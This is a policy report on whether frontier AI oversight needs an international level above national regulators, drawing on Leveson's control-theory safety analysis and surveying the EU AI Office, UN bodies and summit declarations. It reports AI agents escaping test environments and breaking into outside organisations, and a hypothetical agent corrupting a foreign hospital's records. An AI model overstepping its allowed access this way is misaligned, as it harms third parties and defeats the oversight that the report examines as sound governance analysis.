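# The missing international level above national regulators of frontier AI

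## How safety engineers describe layers of control

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that build them. Public oversight of these companies comes mainly from national governments and the European Union. Above that level there are summits, scientific panels, pledges and diplomatic channels, but very little that can give orders to a government or a company. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that legislators write laws for one country while AI systems cross every border. This mismatch raises the question of whether the oversight of frontier AI needs a further level above national regulators, and what that level would have to be able to do.

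Safety engineers who work on aircraft, chemical plants and water supplies often describe oversight as a hierarchy of controllers, each of which limits what the level below may do and receives information back from it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the version that researchers have begun to apply to AI.

### Accidents as failures of control

The older model of accidents describes a chain of events in which one part breaks, which breaks another, until somebody gets hurt. The natural remedy is stronger parts and more spares. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), argued that this model leaves out a growing class of accidents in which nothing breaks.

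One of her cases is a computer-controlled chemical reactor in England. The computer was programmed to respond to any fault in the plant by sounding an alarm and leaving every setting unchanged. Once, a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer followed its program and kept the flow low, so the reactor overheated and vented its contents into the air. Every component had worked as its designers specified, but the plant had no rule that cooling water must flow whenever catalyst does, and no mechanism to enforce one.

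Leveson calls such rules safety constraints and treats safety as the problem of enforcing them. In this view, an accident means some controller, anywhere from the valve to the regulator, failed to impose a constraint or enforce it. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) develops the idea at book length.

A household thermostat illustrates the parts of a control loop. The thermostat is the controller, which keeps the room within limits by acting on it and observing the result. Switching on the heating is a control action, and the temperature sensor's reading is feedback. The process model is the controller's representation of what it controls, here the current temperature, the temperature the householder chose and perhaps a rule or two about how the room warms. Delay is the time from a change in the room to an effective response. It arises because the sensor takes readings at intervals,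 the boiler does not fire at once, and the radiators need time to heat the air.

From control theory, and in particular from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby, Leveson takes four conditions that any controller must meet:

- A goal. The controller has some state to maintain, such as a room at 20 degrees.
- The ability to act. It can change the state of what it controls. A thermostat with a cut wire fails here.
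- A process model. It has a picture of the present state and of what each action would do to it.
- The ability to observe. It can find out the state of what it controls. A thermostat with its sensor above the oven fails here.

People and organisations need all four as much as machines do. In Leveson's example, the manager of an oil refinery needs a picture of how well the staff maintain the safety equipment and know their jobs, while the head of the parent company needs a less detailed picture of many refineries. Observation is often the weak point. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979, operators received a signal that a valve had moved when it had not, because the signal showed only that power had reached the valve. Leveson cites the basic principle that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". A regulator's measuring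 channel is largely what companies choose or are required to report.

### From the legislature to the machine

Leveson's generic diagram of a regulated industry stacks these loops. Each level controls the one below and is controlled by the one above.

| Level | What it sends down | What comes back up to it |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Laws | Government reports, hearings, lobbying, accidents |
| Regulators, courts, insurers, unions, industry and user associations | Regulations, standards, certification, penalties | Certification information, incident reports, whistleblowers |
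| Company management | Safety policy, standards, resources | Risk assessments, status reports, incident reports |
| Project and operations managers | Safety standards, work instructions | Hazard analyses, audit reports, problem reports |
| Operating process: operators, automated controllers, the machine | Commands to the machine | Sensor readings |

The full diagram has two such ladders, one for developing a product and one for operating it. They are linked because safety in use depends partly on the original design. With AI, the two ladders can easily be in different countries.

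In both the 2004 paper and the book, the top box reads "Congress and legislatures". A footnote to the paper explains that Leveson used the United States because she knew it, and that the diagram would need obvious changes for other countries. Her other cases also stop at the national level. An analysis of contaminated drinking water in Ontario assigns the broadest duties to the Canadian federal government. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) analyses the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands, working up from the reactor to the operators, the managers and finally the Dutch regulators. Shell is a multinational, and the change of catalyst behind the explosion had already led to similar incidents at other Shell installations.

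These diagrams usually stop at the state, but the theory doesn't require them to. Leveson says that analysts must draw each system with its own features, so an analyst of an industry with a worldwide rule-maker could add a box for it. Her account of a 1995 air crash includes a cause at the international level. An American Airlines pilot approaching Cali, in Colombia, typed R for a radio beacon called Rozo, but the flight computer used that letter for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and turned the aircraft toward the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations, any of which would account for the slip. The first is a hurried crew, and the last is the lack of a single worldwide standard for the companies that supply electronic navigation databases, which no one country's legislature could have set alone.

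The lack of a level above the legislature is not necessarily a defect, though. Leveson holds that someone suitable must carry each responsibility, but does not claim that safety requires government regulation. Higher levels can also be slow, since standards can take years to write or change, and the technology may have moved on by then. A common remedy for delay is to move responsibility down to people who get the information sooner. Anyone who wants a higher level for AI therefore has to name a job that the lower levels cannot do and show that the new level could do it quickly enough.

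### Four ways a control action can be unsafe

Leveson's model of accidents has a companion method for finding hazards in advance, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. The analyst first lists the losses to avoid, then draws the control structure, then goes through every control action and looks for circumstances in which it would be dangerous. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, sort the dangers into four kinds, with the automatic brakes of an airliner as the example:

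1. The controller does not give the action. The brakes stay off during landing.
2. The controller gives the action when it does harm, or gives it too weakly, too strongly or in the wrong direction. The brakes come on during a normal take-off.
3. The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The brakes engage too long after touchdown.
4. The action stops too soon or goes on too long. The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

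Leveson and Thomas describe the list as provably complete. It covers the commands a controller gives. Failure to carry out a sound command is a separate problem, and an important one when the recipient is a government.

### A model built in country A harms people in country B

Suppose a frontier developer in country A runs an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself. A fault in the developer's safeguards lets the agent into a hospital network in country B, where it corrupts patients' medication records.

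The company could stop the agent in minutes, and its logs record what the agent did. But the staff assume the agent cannot reach outside networks, so nobody reads those logs until Monday. The hospital notices the wrong records on Saturday morning. It can disconnect its own computers but does not know what caused the errors.

B's regulator hears from the hospital on Sunday. After some forensic work, it may trace the intrusion to the company in A. It can warn other hospitals and block the company's services inside B. It cannot enter the company's offices, demand the logs or order it to halt the agent, because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, governments can regulate "only within their borders". If the company earns money in B, the regulator can threaten that business, as the European Commission can with foreign developers, but a fine some months later would come too late to stop the agent.

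A's regulator has the legal power to order a halt, but its information comes from companies in A, and a hospital in B does not report to it. It learns of the harm when the company admits it or when B's government works out whom to contact. Its goal may also be too narrow if A's legislature set it up to protect A's own residents.

A's regulator can act but cannot observe the harm, while B's regulator can observe it but cannot act on its source, so neither meets all four conditions. All four kinds of unsafe control action can follow. A's regulator may give no order because it has not heard about the harm. B's regulator may block the company's public service, which cuts off ordinary users but leaves the agent running. A's order may arrive after the agent has reached a second hospital. A's regulator may also lift the order once its own concerns are met, while B is still finding damage.

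A diagram of the case would show two hierarchies of control, each with a legislature at the top. The harm crosses from one to the other near the bottom, and no institution sits above both.

The two regulators could share information directly, which would be simpler than adding a controller above them. Leveson and Thomas allow controllers at the same level to exchange information without either having authority over the other, and draw this as a horizontal arrow. A duty on each regulator to telephone the other would give A the information it lacks and, if B traced the intrusion quickly, might stop the agent on Sunday instead of Monday, but A could still choose to do nothing. The handbook also warns that when two controllers act on one process and neither controls the other, responsibility can become unclear, since each may assume the other is dealing with the problem. The case for a level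 above both countries therefore depends heavily on how often an informed regulator in A's position would still fail to act, or would pursue a goal that doesn't include protecting B's patients.

### Applications to frontier AI

Researchers have so far applied the method mostly to control within a company. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that it can identify causes of harm that less structured analysis may miss. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a generic developer that uses AI coding agents internally. They reconstructed its control structure from published safety frameworks and enacted law, and where those sources did not cover an element of governance, they recorded it as absent instead of guessing. They found about 50 gaps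 and inconsistencies. Four control actions, including pausing or restricting a system, had no named person or body to carry them out. One controller could widen an agent's deployment, but the documents named no counterpart who could narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues note that the missing controllers may exist but not appear in the public record. They then checked the commitments in the documents against other evidence and turned each unknown into a specific request for disclosure.

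Their system ends at the boundary of the company, with society as an outside stakeholder and no states controlling one another. Work on more ordinary algorithms covers somewhat higher levels. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) maps the oversight of a Dutch city's welfare software through technical, operational, organisational and institutional layers, none of them international. The habit of recording absences is also useful at the level above national regulators, where it is tempting to fill the empty box with the name of a summit or a network because something ought to be there.

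### States can refuse

In the handbook's notation, a higher position on the page means more authority, but it doesn't guarantee obedience. An air traffic controller ranks above a pilot, even though the pilot may disregard the controller's instructions when safety requires it. A government ignoring an instruction is therefore not enough to invalidate the comparison.

This model is hard to apply to states because they are not subject to the same kind of authority. A law gives air traffic controllers their powers and binds pilots without their consent. States are mostly bound only by rules they have accepted, can often withdraw, and usually have no higher authority to compel them to comply. They also negotiate the goal and pay for the controller, whereas a radiator plays no part in setting the thermostat. Writing about the command and control of nuclear weapons in *An Engineering Perspective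 on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) acknowledged that as an engineer she could credibly comment only on the engineering aspects.

Leveson and Thomas distinguish controlling something from being able to provoke a response from it. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control react but does not control it. By that standard, an international panel that only advises is a source of information outside the control hierarchy, even if its report moves a government to act. The distinction is not sharp, because Leveson counts culture, insurance and self-interest among the social controls that can enforce safety. Pressure short of a command may therefore count as control where it reliably changes what governments do.

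## What would count as an international controller

An international controller for frontier AI would be a body above individual states that can change what a developer or a government does and find out whether the change happened. Like any controller, it would also need a goal and a model of the process it controls.

A body is "above" national regulators, or supranational, if its decisions bind a state or a company without the state's agreement to each one. Its members may have agreed to the arrangement at the start, as countries do when they join the European Union, but none of them can escape a particular decision by refusing it. An intergovernmental body is weaker because states cooperate through it, but it cannot bind a state that refuses. Most international organisations are intergovernmental.

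An international controller needs more than legal power. A treaty could oblige a government to halt a dangerous model, but nobody could correct a failure to comply if nobody outside that government could tell whether the model was still running. A body can also sometimes exert control without legal power. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, publishes a list of countries with weak controls. Banks grow wary of those countries, and governments often change their laws to get off the list. A body that could put similar pressure on the United States and China should count as a controller of frontier AI, whatever its founding documents called it, but none exists today.

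### Forums, advisers and standard-setters

Several kinds of international institution are useful but are not controllers. In the earlier example, an AI agent from country A corrupts medication records in country B. A forum would let ministers from both countries discuss the case, perhaps months later. A scientific adviser, such as the UN's panel on AI, could explain how agents get past safeguards, which would improve every regulator's process model but would not stop the agent. A standard-setter could publish a specification for test environments that agents cannot leave, but the company would not have to follow it. An intergovernmental body could ask A to halt the agent, but A could decline. A controller could order the company or A's government to halt the agent, then check the logs.

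The boundaries are not always clear, because a voluntary standard gains force when a regulator with real powers relies on it. For example, no company has to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but the European Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

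### Control over developers and control over states

A controller could act on companies directly or through the governments that host them. Acting directly should be faster, but it works only if the controller has some leverage over the company, such as customers, staff or computers in the controller's territory. Acting through a government lets the controller use that country's police and courts to gain entry to a data centre, but it also gives the government a chance to stall or refuse.

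The European Commission can fine an AI company directly, and it can take an EU member government to the Court of Justice for failing to apply EU law. Global bodies mostly have to work through governments.

Control over companies also doesn't cover what governments themselves do with AI. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A body meant to restrain states competing over AI would therefore need authority over those states, however much power it had over companies.

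### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, is the main counterexample to the claim that no supranational body controls frontier AI. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that develop general-purpose AI models and place them on the EU market, including companies based outside the EU.

The Commission's goal is fairly clear. It told Fortune (2026) that the rules cover systemic risks including loss of control, cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. To pursue that goal it has a ladder of powers, which it would usually climb in this order:

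1. Dialogue. The European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues with companies as its "first tool of choice". These began in 2025, a year before the formal powers.
2. Requests for information. A company that ignores a formal request, or gives a misleading answer, risks a fine for that alone.
3. Evaluation. The Commission, or independent experts it appoints, can examine a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says that access may include source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model and the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. It may extend to everything the company's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do.
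4. Measures. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the Commission may request that a company reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. If the company offers commitments during a formal dialogue, the Commission can make them binding.
5. Fines. *Article 101* sets the ceiling at 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company that fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93 can be fined, so the word "request" understates the obligation. The maximum fine is €15 million only for companies with turnover below €500 million. For a company with turnover of €50 billion, it would be €1.5 billion.

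These steps take time. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can act faster if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. It can then order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the EU market. In STPA terms, this guards against a control action that comes too late, although an agent already running on a server in another country would continue.

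The Commission may not be able to observe as well as the law allows. The Next Web reported that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026. The Commission had no enforcement powers then, so the delay is weak evidence of what would happen now. But in November the AI Office was using a *Call for participants* for a workshop to seek outside experts' advice on what it calls embedded evaluations. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, noted criticism in Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Also, until 2 August 2027, the Act will not apply to general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

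### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious test of these powers concerns two sets of break-ins in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during testing.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said publicly in October that such requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She did not name the recipients.

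On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the Bloomberg report, which said that proceedings could open in December or slip to January and that the Commission wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

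Both companies have answered, so the feedback channel works at least to that extent, but it is slow. OpenAI disclosed its breach in July, the formal requests followed in October, and by early December the Commission had not announced any proceedings. That pace may suit a regulator that wants to change how companies run future tests, but it was too slow to help Hugging Face during the attack.

### Whether the AI Act covers tests

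The Commission may also lack jurisdiction over the break-ins. Article 2(8) of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. Under Recital 25, the Act should support innovation and respect the freedom of science. Both sets of break-ins happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that they fall outside the Act.

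The same article says the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents reached real networks, but it is unclear whether an escape turns a test that the company meant to be sealed into a real-world one.

Another reply is that a model may already be in service when a company uses it internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, works through the arguments for this reading. The Act defines putting a system into service to include supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union", which could cover a company's use of its own unreleased AI. The phrase "in the Union" is a problem for the Commission, though, because a developer might keep such a system in California. Other provisions, including one about AI output used in the Union, might close part of that gap. Article 2(6) also exempts models that a company develops and puts into service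 solely for scientific research. Pistillo describes the Act's application to internal use as an open question.

The Commission's better argument probably rests on the company's duty to assess risk rather than on regulating the test itself. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and Pistillo points to wording in the Act and the Code of Practice that extends this duty over a model's whole life, including development before release. On that view, the Commission could ask whether the company's risk assessment had properly considered an escape. People familiar with the matter similarly told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would still have to link the model in the test to a model that the Act covers, and a company facing a large fine would have good reason to contest that link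 in court.

If the companies win this argument, the Commission could control what they sell but little of what they do beforehand. That would seriously limit a regulator concerned with loss of control, since the summer's break-ins came from testing, not from a product customers were using.

### How much of the gap the Commission fills

The European Commission is a supranational body that holds control actions over frontier AI, so the claim that no such body exists is false as stated. For models on the EU market, the Commission has a goal, legal means to act, a growing body of information and rights of access, and it can act against a company from any country. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that "a US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach".

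It is still true, more narrowly, that no body holds such powers over the governments that host the leading developers. Mistral AI has its headquarters in Paris, so the Commission has authority over both the company and, in matters of EU law, the French government. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. The Commission can pressure OpenAI by threatening its European business, but it cannot instruct the United States government. The Commission's position toward OpenAI is much like that of the regulator in country B, except that it has a far larger market to bargain with.

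That market may give the EU a lot of leverage. A developer that changes a model to keep its European customers may well sell the changed version everywhere. The leverage shrinks if the company decides Europe is not worth the trouble, or if the dangerous model never goes on sale. The host government can also push back. President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law, according to The Next Web.

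The AI Act also has a narrower goal than an international controller would. Article 93 allows the Commission to require mitigation after an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk "at Union level". If an agent from California damaged hospitals in Kenya and nowhere else, the Commission would not obviously have grounds to act. EU leaders do not seem to regard the Act as a substitute for something wider. Uuk reports that the EU has backed a proposal, led by Finland and Norway with 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

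### The UN Security Council

On paper, the Security Council has authority over states around the world, which the Commission lacks. The UN Charter obliges every member to carry out the Council's decisions. When the Council finds a threat to peace, it can impose sanctions or authorise force. It has also created inspectorates, including one for Iraq's weapons programmes in 1991, so it could in principle create one to observe AI development.

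To make a binding decision, the UN Security Council needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. By this report's definition, the Council is in effect supranational for 188 UN members and intergovernmental for the other five, which include the United States and China, the countries with the most advanced AI developers. The Council could order almost any other country to shut down a data centre, but an order against an American or Chinese one would need the consent of the government concerned.

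On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France, which held the presidency, argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses more accessible in cyber security, biology and chemistry.

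The Council heard from the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Many of their requests concerned observation. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, and Clement Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share full records of their agents' actions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further and proposed narrow prohibitions, such as one on using AI to develop biological weapons, and a way for states to verify one another's commitments.

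Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same meeting that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". As long as that remains American policy, the US veto makes a binding resolution against a US developer very unlikely. A resolution that both Washington and Beijing wanted, perhaps on AI and biological weapons, would not face that obstacle, and the Council already has a legal instrument it could use.

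### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The UN General Assembly established the Global Dialogue in August 2025, together with the scientific panel. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that more than 3,000 people took part, with delegations from 163 countries. The Dialogue therefore has far wider membership than any other body in this section except the UN itself.

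It is a forum. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists the initiatives that Secretary-General António Guterres announced there, including a child safety pledge, a fund for AI and a network for building countries' technical capacity. None of them involves giving orders to a developer or a government.

Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the creation of the Dialogue and the scientific panel, told Stokel-Walker that the only chance to review the two bodies and "potentially give it more teeth" comes in 2027 or 2028. Even then, he had in mind work on norms and principles. Nighat Dad, a former member of the panel, said in the same article that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and their host governments.

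### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty's full name is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it that year. China took no part in the negotiations.

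The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It then binds only the states that have ratified it, not those that have only signed. The ratifying states must report to a conference of the parties on what they have done. The conference can discuss the reports and make recommendations, but it cannot fine a government or inspect a company.

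The convention's scope is also a poor fit for frontier AI. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It mostly excludes research and development until a system is available for use, except for tests that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each state chooses whether to apply the convention's principles to private companies or to address them through other suitable measures. The treaty may still lead to better national laws. Under it, states are expected to set up controllers at home and meet to describe the results.

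### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The founders do not include the United States or any EU member state.

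The agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization describes it as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), it is to work through "extensive consultation and joint contribution" and promote cooperation so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's account mentions no inspections, binding decisions or penalties.

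Its membership is still interesting because China hosts several of the strongest developers outside the United States. If China let the organisation examine Chinese models, the organisation would have access to frontier AI that neither the Global Dialogue nor the Security Council has. Nothing in its announced aims suggests this will happen, and American developers would still be outside the organisation.

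### The bodies against the four conditions

| Body | Goal | Ability to act | Process model | Ability to observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Limit systemic risks in the EU | Fines and market restrictions for companies selling in the EU; no authority over non-member states | Company reports, expert advice and its own evaluations | Broad legal access to models; reach over internal tests in dispute |
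| UN Security Council | Peace and security; no agreed aim for AI | Binding on states, but the United States and China can veto | Briefings from outside experts | No AI inspectors, though it could create them |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Cooperation and shared understanding | None | Reports from the UN scientific panel | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Duties on states that ratify; no penalties | What states report about their own measures | The same state reports; no inspections |
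| World AI Cooperation Organization | Cooperation on beneficial, safe and fair AI | None announced | None announced | None announced |

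## What summit declarations ask of states and companies

Governments have responded to frontier AI mainly by meeting and signing declarations. A declaration would work as a control action if it required a particular state or company to do something by a certain date, and if somebody then checked and penalized those who had not done it. None of the main summit declarations since 2023 appoints anyone to check whether the signatories keep their commitments or sets a penalty for breaking them. The declarations differ in whom the signatories address, how firmly they commit themselves and whether they set a date.

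### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The United Kingdom held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration together with the EU. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks while each country developed its own policies. They affirmed that developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems. They also encouraged companies to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, but companies are free to decline. The only firm date applied to the governments, which planned to meet again in 2024.

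At that meeting, held in Seoul in May, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, which supported creating AI institutes and cooperation between them. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. China attended but did not sign it.

The ministers in Seoul came closer to building a controller than anyone had at Bletchley. They said they would work on thresholds, the capability levels at which a model would pose severe risks unless someone reduced them, and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. An agreed threshold would serve the same purpose as the temperature set on a thermostat. Without one, two governments can look at the same test result and disagree about whether anything is wrong. A later section covers the safety pledges that companies made in Seoul.

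The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the declaration from the AI Action Summit held in France in February 2025, contained no thresholds. It gave priority to the public interest and to narrowing digital divides. On safety, participants praised the two earlier summits and noted companies' voluntary commitments. Fifty-eight countries signed, including China and India, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025).

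The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the 2025 Paris AI summit declaration, for different reasons. A British spokesperson, quoted in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with national security. VOV World's *US, UK refuse to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reports that US Vice President JD Vance wanted international rules that would encourage AI rather than strangle it. A stronger text might have won over the British but would probably have put off the Americans even more.

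About 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration of India's summit in New Delhi in February 2026, including China and two returning endorsers, the United States and the United Kingdom. Most of the text concerned sharing the benefits of AI through initiatives that states could choose to join. On security, the endorsers emphasised voluntary measures led by industry.

The United States and China have both signed two summit declarations, at Bletchley and in New Delhi, and neither required much of them. When ministers tried to agree on thresholds, China did not join. Four summits are too few to show that only weak declarations can attract both countries, especially since the American government changed between the second and the third. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

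### Three appeals in autumn 2026

After the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026, governments issued three further appeals between September and November, before the Geneva summit and outside the regular summit series.

| | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November | Bridgetown summit, 23 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backers | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | 9 countries and 9 companies on the latest list that names them | The UN, Barbados and summit participants |
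| Sought from companies | Safety protocols, testing before release, independent evaluation | Disclosure of risks, shutdown mechanisms, support for outside evaluation | Investment in AI capacity in poorer countries |
| Sought from states | Common standards, shared incident reports, a look at creating an international institution | A common evaluation framework, early warning, channels for whistleblowers | Talks on a framework for managing AI risks |
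| Deadline | None | None | One year for the framework |

At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, led the first appeal. Earlier in September, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had publicly warned about how fast AI was developing. Støre responded that the government would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026).

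The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 leaders at launch, from the European Commission and 20 countries, with two from Finland. Some press reports give a slightly higher number of countries. The Call remains open to others.

Its first request is for companies to develop safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for the evaluators to assess the risks. The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies, because a company can promise to test its models but only a legislature or a regulator can make testing mandatory. In the second request, the leaders ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, but they don't ask anyone to pass a law requiring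 the tests.

The third request is the most relevant to the missing international level, and it goes further than any earlier summit declaration. The leaders want UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

Such an institution's standards would give it a goal. Verification might also let it observe, although enabling verification could mean anything from sending inspectors to publishing a manual for national ones. It would be weakest in its ability to act. If a model crossed a threshold, the institution would call a meeting, where states would decide what to do. If the model belonged to an American company and the United States objected, the other states would have about as much power as the regulator in country B, though they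 would be much better informed. A meeting could still help if it happened within days and put the host government under pressure. The Call does not say who would set the thresholds, and the Seoul ministers' experience suggests that setting them will be hard.

The countries with the strongest developers did not sign. A day after the launch, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the absentees. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, did sign. The Commission can already fine American developers that sell in Europe, so it at least has the legal power to begin the work described in the first two requests.

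### The Paris Call

France, the United Kingdom and Japan did join the next appeal, which President Emmanuel Macron launched from the Élysée Palace on 9 November, and companies signed it too. The first list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six countries, ten companies and four civil society organisations. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The added countries were Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. By 23 November, Macron was speaking of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

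Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the call at its launch, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

The signatories committed to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, particularly cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. This could help a regulator in a country with no testing staff of its own. The text includes no date for the framework and no host for the repository.

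The Paris Call's second commitment, on responsibility, has the firmest language in any of these documents. The signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but "competent national authorities" establish or recognise those standards and oversee compliance. Where a government has neither set nor recognised standards for frontier AI, the commitment therefore requires nothing new of developers. In Leveson's hierarchy, the Paris Call supports the national level and adds no level above it.

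Developers also promised to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, and to support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They acknowledged the danger that people could remove the safeguards from models whose weights anyone can download, but wanted to keep the benefits of releasing such models.

The promise that drew most attention was to implement "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". The promise is voluntary, but it extends to training and internal use, where the reach of the EU's AI Act is disputed. A developer cannot, however, shut down a copy of a model that somebody else has downloaded, or one that has escaped to another company's servers. The developers also did not say what would oblige them to use the mechanisms or who could order them to. Carlucci and colleagues found the same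 gap in their study of a generic developer, where nobody in particular was responsible for pausing a system.

In the hospital example, a quick warning from country B might have helped. A better switch would not have helped, because the company could already stop its agent within minutes.

The third commitment covers information sharing, reporting and early warning. The signatories describe rapid alert systems as essential, but they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and of exploring whether a new cooperation mechanism would help and what it might cover. Governments did commit to secure channels for whistleblowers, which would be useful in a case like this one if an employee noticed the intrusion before the managers did. They also recognised a need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including when the harm crosses a border. The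 hospital might eventually get compensation under such laws.

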